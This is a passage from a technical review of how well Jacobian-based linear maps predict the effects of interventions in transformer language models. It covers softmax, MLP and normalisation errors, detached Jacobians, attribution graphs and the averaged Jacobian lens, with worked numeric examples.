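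Conversely, a Jacobian from a head that already puts nearly all its weight on one token can underestimate the change. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) shows that the Jacobian's norm is at most $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the largest weight. Scores of 4 and 0 give $p = 0.982$, so the norm is at most 0.035. If the first score falls by 4, the Jacobian predicts that its weight falls from 0.98 to 0.91, but the weight actually falls to 0.5 because the two scores are now equal.

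Real heads seem to lie between these extremes. *Chaos in reason* measured how evenly attention was spread in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, on a scale from 0 (all on one token) to 1 (perfectly even). The values ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 across heads and layers.

Attention also contains products. The score between two tokens is the dot product of a query vector $q$ from the token that is reading and a key vector $k$ from the token it reads. If an intervention changes both, the new score is

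$$(q + \delta q)\cdot(k + \delta k) = q\cdot k + \delta q\cdot k + q\cdot\delta k + \delta q\cdot\delta k.$$

A Jacobian includes the two middle terms and omits the last. The head then multiplies the attention weight by a value vector, and the Jacobian also omits the product of their changes.

In a small example with one-dimensional vectors and unscaled scores, a token attends to itself and to one earlier token. The attending token's query, key and value are all 1, while the earlier token has a key of 1 and a value of 0. The scores are equal, so the output is 0.5. A perturbation then raises the attending token's query, key and value to 1.5.

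- The Jacobian predicts a rise of 0.125 from the change in attention weight and 0.25 from the change in value, or 0.375 in total.
- In the actual computation, the scores become 2.25 and 1.5, the weight becomes 0.679, and the output becomes 1.019, a rise of 0.519.

The fixed-Jacobian prediction is 28% too low, although the softmax alone would have made it too high. When a later token attends to the perturbed one, the later token's query is initially unchanged, so the product of the changes in query and key is zero. The product of the changes in attention weight and value remains. By the next layer, the later token also carries part of the perturbation, so all the products contribute.

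The model also uses a softmax to turn its final logits into token probabilities, so even linear logits give curved probabilities. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in a simplified model, where the logits are exactly linear in the dose, most tokens rise in probability, peak and then fall as tokens with steeper slopes overtake them. For example, if three tokens have logits of 0, $\alpha$ and $2\alpha - 4$, where $\alpha$ is the dose, the second token's probability is 0.50 at $\alpha = 0$, 0.79 at $\alpha = 2$ and 0.12 at $\alpha = 6$. They found the same rise and fall in real language models.

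### MLPs

A standard MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. With ReLU units, the Jacobian includes only the units that are on, and its prediction is exact until a perturbation pushes some unit's input across zero. For example, a unit with an input of −0.5 is off and has a slope of zero, so the Jacobian predicts no response from it at any dose. If its input rises by 1 whenever the dose rises by 1, the unit switches on at a dose of 0.5 and outputs 2.5 at a dose of 3. Each switch puts a corner in the layer's response, and when thousands of units switch at different doses, the corners blend into a curve that looks smooth.

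GPT-2 uses GELU, a rounded version of ReLU. Its formula is $x\Phi(x)$ and its derivative is $\Phi(x) + x\varphi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\varphi$ is its density. *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal* (Liu, Golatkar and Soatto, 2023) gives derivatives for attention, LayerNorm and GELU that let one forward pass carry a first-order perturbation through a whole transformer. The paper's printed GELU derivative has $\Phi$ where $\varphi$ belongs, which would give a slope of 1.68 at $x = 1$ instead of the correct 1.08.

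Most newer models use gated MLPs, which multiply two numbers in every unit:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\phi(W_{\mathrm{gate}}x)\odot W_{\mathrm{up}}x\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate, and $\phi$ is usually SiLU, another rounded ReLU. Writing $g = W_{\mathrm{gate}}x$ and $u = W_{\mathrm{up}}x$, the product rule gives

$$J = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big[\mathrm{diag}(\phi(g))\,W_{\mathrm{up}} + \mathrm{diag}(u\odot\phi'(g))\,W_{\mathrm{gate}}\big].$$

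One term holds the gate fixed while the other factor changes, and the second term holds that factor fixed while the gate changes. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* separates the same two paths. The Jacobian leaves out the effect of both factors changing together.

A single SiLU unit with $g = u = 1$ outputs 0.73. If $g$ and $u$ both increase by 1, the Jacobian predicts that the output will rise by 1.66, but it rises by 2.79. Of the missing 1.13, 1.03 comes from the product of the changes in $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ and $u$, and 0.10 comes from the curvature of the gate. SiLU is nearly a straight line once the gate is well above zero, so the unit behaves like a product of two linear functions and its response grows with the square of the size of the change. The normalisation before the MLP limits this growth by limiting the length of the input vector.

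### Removing normalisation from trained models

Researchers have tested how much of the error comes from normalisation by removing it. Heimersheim (*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, 2024) first did this for GPT-2 small. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, 2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced division by each token's own standard deviation with division by a fixed average, one normalisation layer at a time, and fine-tuned the model between replacements. The final models predicted text almost as well as the originals, with the loss rising by about 0.03 for the largest, GPT-2 XL.

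They then checked a common estimate of each attention head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit. The estimate holds the final normalisation scale at its clean value. In the original GPT-2 small, it differed from the true direct effect by 49% of the average effect, and in the model without normalisation the error was exactly zero. The 49% error comes from treating the scale as a constant, so it is not the error of a true derivative.

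Attribution patching uses a true derivative to estimate what would happen if one replaced an activation with the activation from another prompt. Baroni and colleagues tested whether these estimates improve without normalisation, which had a reputation for spoiling them. On 480 prompts in which GPT-2 small had to predict which of two people a sentence would name next, the average improvement across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so there was no detectable gain. They conclude that other nonlinearities probably limit the method. The result is evidence against normalisation being the main source of error, but it comes from one task in a small model. They also replaced the entire residual stream at a position, which is a large perturbation, so the result doesn't settle the matter for smaller ones.

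### The remainder as a change in the Jacobian

All of these errors have the same form. Imagine adding the perturbation gradually, as $t\delta$ with $t$ running from 0 to 1. At each moment the output changes at the rate $J(h+t\delta)\delta$, by the chain rule, and adding up these changes gives an exact identity:

$$f(h+\delta) - f(h) = \int_0^1 J(h+t\delta)\,\delta\,dt.$$

The true response is therefore $\delta$ multiplied by the average Jacobian along the path. Subtracting the prediction $J(h)\delta$ leaves the remainder,

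$$\int_0^1 \big[J(h+t\delta) - J(h)\big]\,\delta\,dt.$$

A fixed Jacobian taken at $h$ fails to the extent that $J\delta$ changes along the path. In the softmax example with a score raised by 4, the slope falls from 0.25 to 0.018. Its average is 0.12, and multiplying it by 4 gives the correct rise of 0.48. The identity also holds for functions with corners. For the ReLU unit at input 1 with a dose of −3, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3 and the response is −1.

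The toy block with $g(x,y) = (xy, x^2/2)$ is even simpler, since its Jacobian changes at a steady rate and the average equals the value at the midpoint. For $h = (1,2)$ and $\delta = (0.1, 0.2)$, the midpoint is $(1.05, 2.1)$, and

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3.1 & 1.05 \\ 1.05 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 0.2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.52 \\ 0.305\end{pmatrix},$$

which is exactly the measured response.

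If the fixed matrix $\bar J$ came from another text, the error also includes $(J(h) - \bar J)\delta$, so the relative error levels off at small doses instead of approaching zero.

To bound the remainder, suppose that $J$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. At point $t$ on the path, the activation has moved by $t\lVert\delta\rVert$, so the Jacobian has changed by at most $Lt\lVert\delta\rVert$. It follows that

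$$\lVert\text{remainder}\rVert \le \int_0^1 Lt\lVert\delta\rVert\cdot\lVert\delta\rVert\,dt = \frac{L}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2.$$

For the toy block, $L$ is about 1.15 and the bound is 0.029, while the actual remainder has length 0.021. The bound assumes the worst direction, so it is often loose. It doesn't apply to ReLU units, because their slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point and no finite $L$ exists. Attention is also difficult, because its slope has no upper limit if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. A practical value of $L$ has to describe the range of activations that the model produces.

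When $f$ has second derivatives, the leading part of the remainder in output coordinate $i$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H_i\,\delta,$$

where the Hessian $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of that coordinate. Its diagonal entries describe how the response to each input coordinate curves on its own, and the rest describe interactions between coordinates. For the toy block this term is the entire remainder.

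Integrating along a path can also give bounds without a Hessian. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) uses this method to prove that the total change in a softmax's weights never exceeds the largest change in any score. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) derive a worst-case error for a steering controller that relies on linearised blocks.

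### How errors travel through depth

Let $\Delta_\ell$ be the true change in the activation entering block $\ell$. The block turns it into

$$\Delta_{\ell+1} = J_\ell\Delta_\ell + r_\ell,$$

where $r_\ell$ is the remainder that this block creates. The linear prediction follows the same rule without $r_\ell$. If $e_\ell$ is the true change minus the predicted one, subtracting the two rules gives

$$e_{\ell+1} = J_\ell e_\ell + r_\ell.$$

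The intervention starts with no error, so after the last block

$$e_L = \sum_{k} J_{L-1}\cdots J_{k+1}\,r_k.$$

Each block adds a new remainder, which is then multiplied by the Jacobians of all later blocks, just as the perturbation is. This formula is exact if each $r_k$ is the remainder for the true perturbation reaching that block.

The two toy blocks from earlier show both parts. The first block's remainder is $(0.02, 0.005)$, which the second block's Jacobian maps to $(0.085, 0.065)$. The second block adds a new remainder of $(0.159, 0.135)$. Their sum, $(0.244, 0.200)$, is the whole shortfall in the two-block prediction.

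If later blocks stretch every vector equally, the remainder from an earlier block stays the same size relative to the response. Growth still increases the relative error, because each new remainder depends on the square of the perturbation's size. Suppose 30 blocks all have the same $L$ and each multiplies lengths by the same factor. To leading order, the largest possible relative error is $L\lVert\delta\rVert/2$ multiplied by 30 if lengths stay constant, by about 150 if they grow by 10% per block, and by about 11 if they shrink by 10% per block.

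*Chaos in reason* followed small random perturbations of the input through its trained 1.5-billion-parameter transformer. They grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank towards the end. In the middle layers, the length of the perturbation scaled with its initial length raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, where exact proportionality would give a power of 1. So for these small perturbations, the accumulated remainders hardly affected the length of the response. The fit does not test whether the response kept the same direction, or how the model responds to the much larger vectors used in steering.

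How much a perturbation grows also depends on its direction. A standard measure of growth is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* defines as the logarithm of the stretching factor, divided by the number of layers. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured the largest exponent in two small Pythia models during training, using eight prompts of 16 tokens. Training made the individual blocks stretch perturbations much more, but the exponent for the whole stack changed far less, rising only from 0.45 to 0.58 in the 12-layer model.

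An exponent of 0.58 over 12 layers means that the stack can stretch a perturbation about a thousandfold. Multiplying the maximum stretch of each block, as a simple worst-case bound would do, gives a factor in the tens of trillions by Farid's figures. The product is so much larger because the direction one block stretches most is usually not the direction the next block stretches most. Bounds built this way can be far too pessimistic to help estimate the actual error.

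The low effective rank that Fernando and Guitchounts found also affects which remainders matter. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank was about seven for the whole stack but about 436 for the last block alone. A remainder that arises near the output can therefore persist in many directions, while an early one mostly fades relative to the strongest responses unless it lies along one of a few favoured directions. The perturbation itself fades in the same way, so if it lies mostly outside those directions, even a small early remainder within them can end up larger than the predicted response. Training produces much of the low rank. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank of the whole stack fell from about 326 at random initialisation to 42 at the end of pretraining.

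## Maps taken from one input: true derivatives and frozen nonlinearities

The error formulas in the previous section start from the true derivative at the clean activation, the local Jacobian. Researchers also use that name for a different matrix. They run the model on one input, hold the gates, attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from that run, and differentiate what remains. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, calls the result a detached Jacobian. It reproduces the model's output almost exactly, but it is not the model's derivative and can predict the effect of an intervention poorly.

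### Tangents and chords

Most nonlinear operations in a modern transformer multiply their input by a factor that depends on that same input. SiLU is $x\,\sigma(x)$, where the sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ acts as a gate between 0 and 1. RMSNorm multiplies an activation by a scale, and attention multiplies value vectors by attention weights. Each operation has the form $f(x) = A(x)\,x$, so the product rule gives

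$$J = A(x) + \frac{\partial A}{\partial x}\,x.$$

The local Jacobian includes both terms. The detached Jacobian keeps only $A(x)$, and multiplying that by $x$ gives the output by definition.

At $x = 2$, SiLU's gate is 0.881. The detached slope is therefore 0.881, and $0.881 \times 2$ returns the output, 1.762, exactly. Multiplying the true derivative, 1.091, by 2 gives 2.182 instead. If the input moves to 3, the output rises by 1.096. The true derivative's prediction is off by only 0.5%, while the detached slope predicts a rise of 0.881, which is 20% too low. Even for tiny changes, the detached slope is still 19% too low. Each matrix is therefore accurate for only one of the two tasks, reconstructing the output or predicting the change.

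On a graph of SiLU, the true derivative is the slope of the tangent at $x = 2$, and the detached slope is the slope of the chord from the origin to that point. The chord gives the exact change in output for one large change in input, setting it to zero. The table adds a normalised activation and two examples from the previous section.

| Change | Detached prediction | Local prediction | Actual change |
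|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, input from 2 to 3 | 0.881 | 1.091 | 1.096 |
| SiLU, input from 2 to 0 | −1.762 | −2.182 | −1.762 |
| Gated unit, $g$ and $u$ both from 1 to 2 | 0.73 | 1.66 | 2.79 |
| Attention, query, key and value from 1 to 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.519 |
| Normalisation, activation doubled in length | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the gated unit and the attention example, both matrices omit the interactions, but the detached one also omits the first-order change in the gate or the attention weight. The two matrices differ most for normalisation. Its derivative removes any component along $h$, so $Jh$ is zero and the local Jacobian reconstructs none of the output. The same zero correctly predicts that the output doesn't change when $h$ doubles in length. For perturbations perpendicular to $h$, the two matrices agree.

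The chord may help explain why frozen maps sometimes do well on large changes. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) used similar freezing rules to estimate the effects of replacing MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects, compared with 0.006 for ordinary gradients.

### ReLU networks and biases

The idea of reconstructing an output from a Jacobian comes from image-denoising networks that use ReLU units and have no biases (constants added to a layer's output). In these networks the two matrices coincide. A two-layer example computes

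$$W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x) = W_2 D W_1 x,$$

where the diagonal matrix $D$ has a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. A small change in $x$ leaves $D$ alone unless some unit sits exactly at zero, so $\partial A/\partial x$ is zero and freezing $D$ discards nothing. The matrix $W_2DW_1$ is therefore also the true derivative. A SiLU gate, by contrast, changes with every change in its input.

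With a bias, $Jx$ no longer reconstructs the output, even for ReLU, so the prediction needs a constant term. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ at $x = 1$, the output is 1 but $Jx$ is 2. Many open-weight language models omit biases from their linear layers, which is why Golden can do without a constant. GPT-2 has biases throughout and would need one. The constant must account for biases in a value vector or an MLP's output, which add directly to the result, but not for those in a query, a key or a gate, which affect only numbers that the method freezes.

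### Golden's procedure

The method works on one text at a time.

1. Run the model with the normalisation scales, activation gates and attention weights detached. Detaching is an instruction in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, that makes the software treat a number as a constant when it differentiates. The model's output stays the same.
2. Differentiate the final output vector, from which the model predicts the next token, with respect to the embedding of each input token. This gives one matrix $J_i^+$ per token.
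3. Multiply each matrix by its own token's embedding and add up the results:

$$y = \sum_i J_i^+ x_i.$$

The matrices depend on the whole text because every token influences the attention weights and gates, so changing one word requires computing a new set. Computing a set for an eight-token text with Llama 3.2 3B takes about 10 seconds on a GPU.

Golden tested the method on models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 families. The largest was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B. The reconstruction error was about $10^{-3}$ of the output's spread in 16-bit arithmetic and $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a later version of the work, reports an error below $10^{-13}$ relative to the length of the output in 64-bit arithmetic.

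Rounding error in an exact identity shrinks in this way as numerical precision increases. The result confirms that the code detached the right terms, but it isn't evidence that trained language models are close to linear, because the identity would hold just as well for random weights. The later version describes the model as "pointwise" linear and states that the map is accurate only at the input that produced it. It adds that this matters less for language models, since real tokens supply only a fixed set of embeddings. That is a fair defence of the method as a description of one prediction, but interventions add arbitrary vectors to activations, so predicting their effects requires a map that is accurate away from the original point.

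### What an exact reconstruction leaves open

Reconstruction places few constraints on a matrix. Llama 3.2 3B has a width of 3,072, so matching the output imposes 3,072 equations, while each token's matrix has about 9.4 million entries. For a single token with embedding $x$ and output $y$, the matrix

$$\frac{y\,x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

also reconstructs the output exactly, whatever the model does in between. It predicts no response at all to any perturbation perpendicular to $x$.

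Sensible freezing rules can disagree. A gated unit with $g = 2$ and $u = 1$ outputs $\mathrm{SiLU}(2) \times 1 = 1.762$. Golden freezes the whole factor $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$, which gives a slope of 0 for $g$ and 1.762 for $u$. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues freeze only the sigmoid and halve the gradient through the product, which gives slopes of 0.44 and 0.88. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies the same halving rule. Both pairs of slopes return 1.762 when multiplied by $(2, 1)$. But if $g$ rises by 1, Golden's rule predicts no change and the halving rule predicts a rise of 0.44. The output actually rises by 1.10, close to the local Jacobian's prediction of 1.09.

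This affects how to interpret the structure of a detached Jacobian. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions, and Golden summarises them with the stable rank, the sum of their squares divided by the largest square. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, so a single direction dominates. The main directions can also be decoded into words. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading output directions of its matrices decode to candidates such as "most" and "first", and the leading input directions decode to prompt words such as "bridge" and "Marin".

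These findings describe how the frozen computation maps a particular text to its prediction. They don't show that the real model responds to perturbations along only one or two directions, because the detached Jacobian leaves out part of every response. Fernando and Guitchounts's finding of low effective rank is better evidence of that because they used true derivatives, although only for one-token inputs.

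Golden also tried reusing a detached Jacobian on new text. From the phrase "The Golden Gate", which the model completes with "Bridge", *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* takes the matrix $J^+_{\mathrm{steer}}$ that leads to an intermediate layer. It applies this matrix to the embeddings of another text and mixes the result into that text's activation:

$$h_{\mathrm{steered}} = \lambda\,h_{\mathrm{new}} + (1-\lambda)\,J^+_{\mathrm{steer}}\,x_{\mathrm{new}}.$$

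Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Llama 3.1 8B placed the bridge on a hiking trail in the Grand Canyon, and Gemma 3 12B turned it into a Broadway show. The later version presents this as validation that the detached Jacobian captures semantic representations. The three pilot examples show that the matrix carries the concept into unrelated text, but adding a single fixed vector might have done the same, because a matrix dominated by a few output directions sends most inputs towards those directions. The examples also don't compare a predicted response with a measured one.

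### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) freezes nonlinearities to trace the steps a model takes to reach its output on one prompt. The paper studies an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method first trains a transcoder, a wide network that imitates the model's MLPs with only a few units active at a time. These units are called features, and many respond to a recognisable concept, such as Michael Jordan or a number ending in 6. In the paper's cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

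Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder alters the model's behaviour. With their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original on only half of a set of test prompts. So for each prompt they build a local replacement model, which differs from the plain replacement in three ways:

- Attention weights stay at their values from the original model's run on that prompt.
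- Normalisation denominators stay at their original values too.
- Each MLP's reconstruction gets an error term, equal to the original output minus the transcoder's version of it.

Every activation and logit then matches the original exactly. Features still switch on and off, but each feature's input, before its threshold is applied, is a linear function of earlier features' activations.

The Jacobian behind these graphs differs from Golden's in its treatment of MLPs. Golden carries the derivative through each MLP with its gates frozen, whereas Ameisen and colleagues hold the whole MLP output constant and let features represent that part of the computation. Their matrix, written here as $J^{\mathrm{fr}}_\ell$, therefore contains only paths through residual connections, which copy a vector, and attention heads, which multiply it by $A_{ts}W_OW_V$ with $A_{ts}$ fixed. If source feature $s$ writes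 the vector $d_{s,\ell}$ at layer $\ell$ and target feature $t$ reads the stream with the vector $e_t$, the weight between them is

$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_\ell e_t^\top J^{\mathrm{fr}}_\ell\, d_{s,\ell}.$$

Multiplying this weight by the source's activation gives the strength of the edge between the two features in the attribution graph.

Suppose a target feature receives input from one feature with activation 3 and weight 0.4, another with activation 2 and weight −0.2, and an error term that contributes 0.3. Its total input is $1.2 - 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.1$. If a researcher sets the first feature to zero, the graph predicts an input of −0.1, which would switch off a target with a threshold of zero. This prediction holds the error term at 0.3, but in the real model, the part of the MLP output that the transcoder failed to capture can also change in response to the intervention.

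The error terms are substantial. The largest transcoders had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% in the 18-layer model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku. On an obfuscated request for malware, almost all the nodes on the obfuscated tokens were error terms, so the graph could not show why the model refused. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a completeness score of 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Completeness measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features instead of error terms. A high score limits how much the error terms can leave unexplained, but it still measures reconstruction only on the original prompt.

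Adding a remainder term can make almost any decomposition exact. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses Taylor expansions to rewrite a network of $L$ residual blocks as $2^L$ paths from input to output plus a remainder. Adding higher-order terms does not necessarily make the remainder vanish, and the paper presents the expansions as ways to rewrite a computation, not as approximations to it.

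Freezing attention also means that the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to one token over another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced "B" back to a feature for tokens following "(b)" and omitted the step that identified 1945 as correct. Such a graph would not show an intervention that worked by redirecting attention.

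### Perturbation tests

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether their graphs predict the effects of changing features in the original model. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph in turn and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence implied by the graph was 0.72. This suggests that the graph ranks effects fairly well, but the test doesn't show whether it predicts their direction or size, because the influence measure has no sign and the correlation compares only ranks.

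Some agreement was also built into the test, because they kept attention weights fixed in the original model during interventions, so one feature's direct effect on another follows almost entirely from arithmetic. The informative cases are knock-on effects, where suppressing feature A weakens feature B, which should then weaken feature C. Removing a feature was often not enough to change the model's output, so they had to set it to a negative multiple of its original value. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of the relevant mechanisms.

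A stricter test applied the same perturbation at one token position to the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the whole resulting change in activations at each later layer. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the squared length of the original model's change, a cosine similarity of 0.8 would leave an error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ even after the best possible rescaling, so most of the error at this layer is in the direction of the change rather than its size.

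The discrepancies compounded over more layers, and errors in the predicted size of the response grew much faster than errors in its direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators are responsible, because they no longer limit the response as real normalisation does. Larger transcoders, which reconstruct activations better, were slightly worse at predicting the direction of responses and considerably worse at predicting their size.

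Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, built similar graphs for FLUX.1, an image generator, and let attention respond normally during their interventions. In one experiment they tried to correct the model's tendency to give objects their usual colours. Changing features chosen from the graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone, and it destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active together. Annotators judged the images without knowing which intervention had produced them. The experiment supports using the graph to choose which features to change, but the annotators' judgements don't measure how accurately the sizes of the effects were predicted.

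### Right outputs with the wrong derivative

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation. A first-order Taylor approximation has the correct value and slope at the original point, whereas the local replacement model's error terms guarantee only the correct value. A transcoder can match an MLP's output while having a quite different Jacobian.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructs such a case. The original network takes the absolute value of each coordinate separately, and the training data repeat one point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, \ldots)$. A transcoder trained to use few features learns one that recognises $p$ and outputs $p$. For example, such a feature could compute $p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p\cdot x - 2)$, which gives the correct output at $x = p$. Raising the first coordinate by 0.1 from there should change only the first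 output, but this feature raises all three by 0.1. In Olah's preliminary experiments, adding a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original network's removed the memorised feature.

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues measured the same kind of mismatch in the 18-layer model by computing the cosine similarity between each replacement layer's Jacobian and the original MLP's. Agreement seemed to get worse as transcoders grew. One reason is that a transcoder with 100 active features has a Jacobian of rank at most 100, however many directions the MLP responds to. Replacing single features with small matrices that switch on and off gave substantially better agreement for the same number of active units.

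Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out a step of the computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this on a Boolean network with a known mechanism. According to an online account of the experiment, the network computes $(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$ in two layers. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines them. The transcoder reproduced the output for all 16 possible inputs, but under enough pressure to use few features, it activated none in the second layer and wrote the final answer directly from the first. Cutting the connection between the layers breaks the real network, but it would have no effect in the transcoder's version of the circuit, where the final answer doesn't depend on that connection.

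## One matrix for many inputs: averaged Jacobians

Each map in the previous section is specific to one input. To get a single matrix to use on any text, researchers compute the true derivative on many texts and take the mean. The same perturbation can have opposite effects on two texts, and these effects cancel in the mean. An averaged Jacobian is therefore useful only to the extent that the Jacobians are similar across texts.

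### How the Jacobian lens is built

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As Yan and colleagues restate it, the matrix for layer $\ell$ is a mean of Jacobians between pairs of positions:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[J^{(t\leftarrow s)}\big], \qquad s \le t.$$

Each $J^{(t\leftarrow s)}$ is the Jacobian from layer $\ell$ at source position $s$ to the final layer at target position $t$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the mean over all sources, targets and prompts, which gives one square matrix per layer. Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand prompts.

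Each token also has a vector in the residual stream, $v = J_\ell^\top u$, where $u$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix with the fixed weights of the final normalisation folded in. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that $v$ is the steepest first-order steering direction across contexts. In a context with Jacobian $J_c$, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the token's score by $u^\top J_c\delta$. The mean change across contexts is $u^\top J_\ell\delta$. For a given length of $\delta$, this is largest when $\delta$ points along $v$.

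The direction that raises a token's score most on average can still lower it in a particular context. If the gradient of the score is $(4, 1)$ in one context and $(-2, 1)$ in another, the mean is $(1, 1)$. To first order, adding $(1, 1)$ raises the score by 5 in the first context and lowers it by 1 in the second.

Averaging over target positions also affects the size of the predictions. Suppose a perturbation changes the final activation by 1 at its own position and by 0.1 at each of nine later positions. The mean over the ten targets is 0.19, which is about a fifth of the first effect and nearly twice each of the others. The readout still works because normalisation removes the overall scale. Predicting the response at a given position requires a separate average for each distance between source and target.

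Yan and colleagues measured how unevenly position pairs contribute in Qwen3-8B, defining a pair's energy as the squared size of its Jacobian. A small share of the pairs held most of the energy, and this concentration increased with depth. Most high-energy pairs either had a source and target that were the same or close together, or involved one of a few special positions that influenced many later tokens or were influenced by many earlier ones.

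They then rebuilt the lens from selected pairs, using the same 200 examples each time, and tested it on six tasks that require an unstated intermediate concept. The table gives averages over the tasks. The middle column is the number of consecutive layers, ending with the last, whose top readout is the actual next token. The last column is the number of combinations of layer and position at which the concept is among the top ten tokens.

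| Position pairs in the average | Layers showing the next token | Places showing the concept |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Top 50% by energy | 0.98 | 18.60 |
| Top 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Top 10% | 1.00 | 22.00 |
| Top 1% | 0.98 | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| Different positions only | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Keeping only the top 20% of pairs helped most on multilingual prompts, where the concept count rose from 40.07 to 48.40. It did not help on multi-step factual questions, where the count went from 16.58 to 16.35. Yan and colleagues regard the low-energy pairs as noise. That is reasonable for a readout, but a matrix built only from the strongest pairs will overestimate how much a perturbation at one typical position affects another.

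### The logit lens as an identity matrix

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, unembeds an intermediate activation directly. This is the same as setting $J_\ell = I$, so it corresponds to the baseline that predicts a response by copying the perturbation. The two lenses should agree near the output, because few blocks remain there and each passes much of a perturbation through unchanged.

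According to *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues found this agreement in the final layers, while in earlier layers the Jacobian lens recovered content that the logit lens missed. The paper also compares how often the two lenses find tokens that Minerva-7B represents internally but suppresses in its answer. The Jacobian lens found 14 cases against the logit lens's 12 in the first 35% of the layers, 23 against 20 in the next band, 25 against 21 in the late intermediate layers (61% to 94% of the depth), and 17 against 15 in the last layers. The four-case lead in the late intermediate layers is modest, although the paper calls it "absolute dominance". Much of what the Jacobian lens finds in this model is already visible with the identity matrix.

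### What the mean leaves out

In the earlier example, gains of +1 and −1 in different contexts average to 0, so the averaged Jacobian predicts no response. A nonzero average can also be wrong. If a perturbation has a gain of 0 in half of all contexts and 2 in the other half, the average is 1, which is wrong in every context. More data doesn't fix either error, because both come from real differences between contexts.

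If the same small perturbation is added in every context, there is still no fixed matrix with a lower mean squared error than the mean Jacobian. For example, if the gain is 0 in half the contexts and 2 in the other half, predicting 1 gives a mean squared error of 1, while predicting 2 gives an error of 2. The error of any fixed matrix is therefore at least the variance of the individual responses.

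Averaging can also change which directions seem to matter. The matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

each stretch one direction three times as much as the other, but their mean stretches both directions by 2. Ostrow and colleagues, in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, prove a larger version of this: matrices that share the same steeply falling singular values can have an average whose singular values are all equal. They also computed 768 Jacobians for each of four open models, on text that included Wikipedia articles in six languages, code, contracts and recipes, and show that the singular values and directions of the mean can differ greatly from those of the individual matrices. A result about the rank of an averaged Jacobian therefore need not hold on any particular text.

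The order of averaging and multiplying matters too. Suppose two successive blocks both have a gain of +1 in half of contexts and −1 in the other half. The gain through both blocks is always +1, but averaging each block separately and then multiplying gives $0 \times 0 = 0$. The Jacobian lens avoids this problem by averaging the derivative of the whole path to the final layer.

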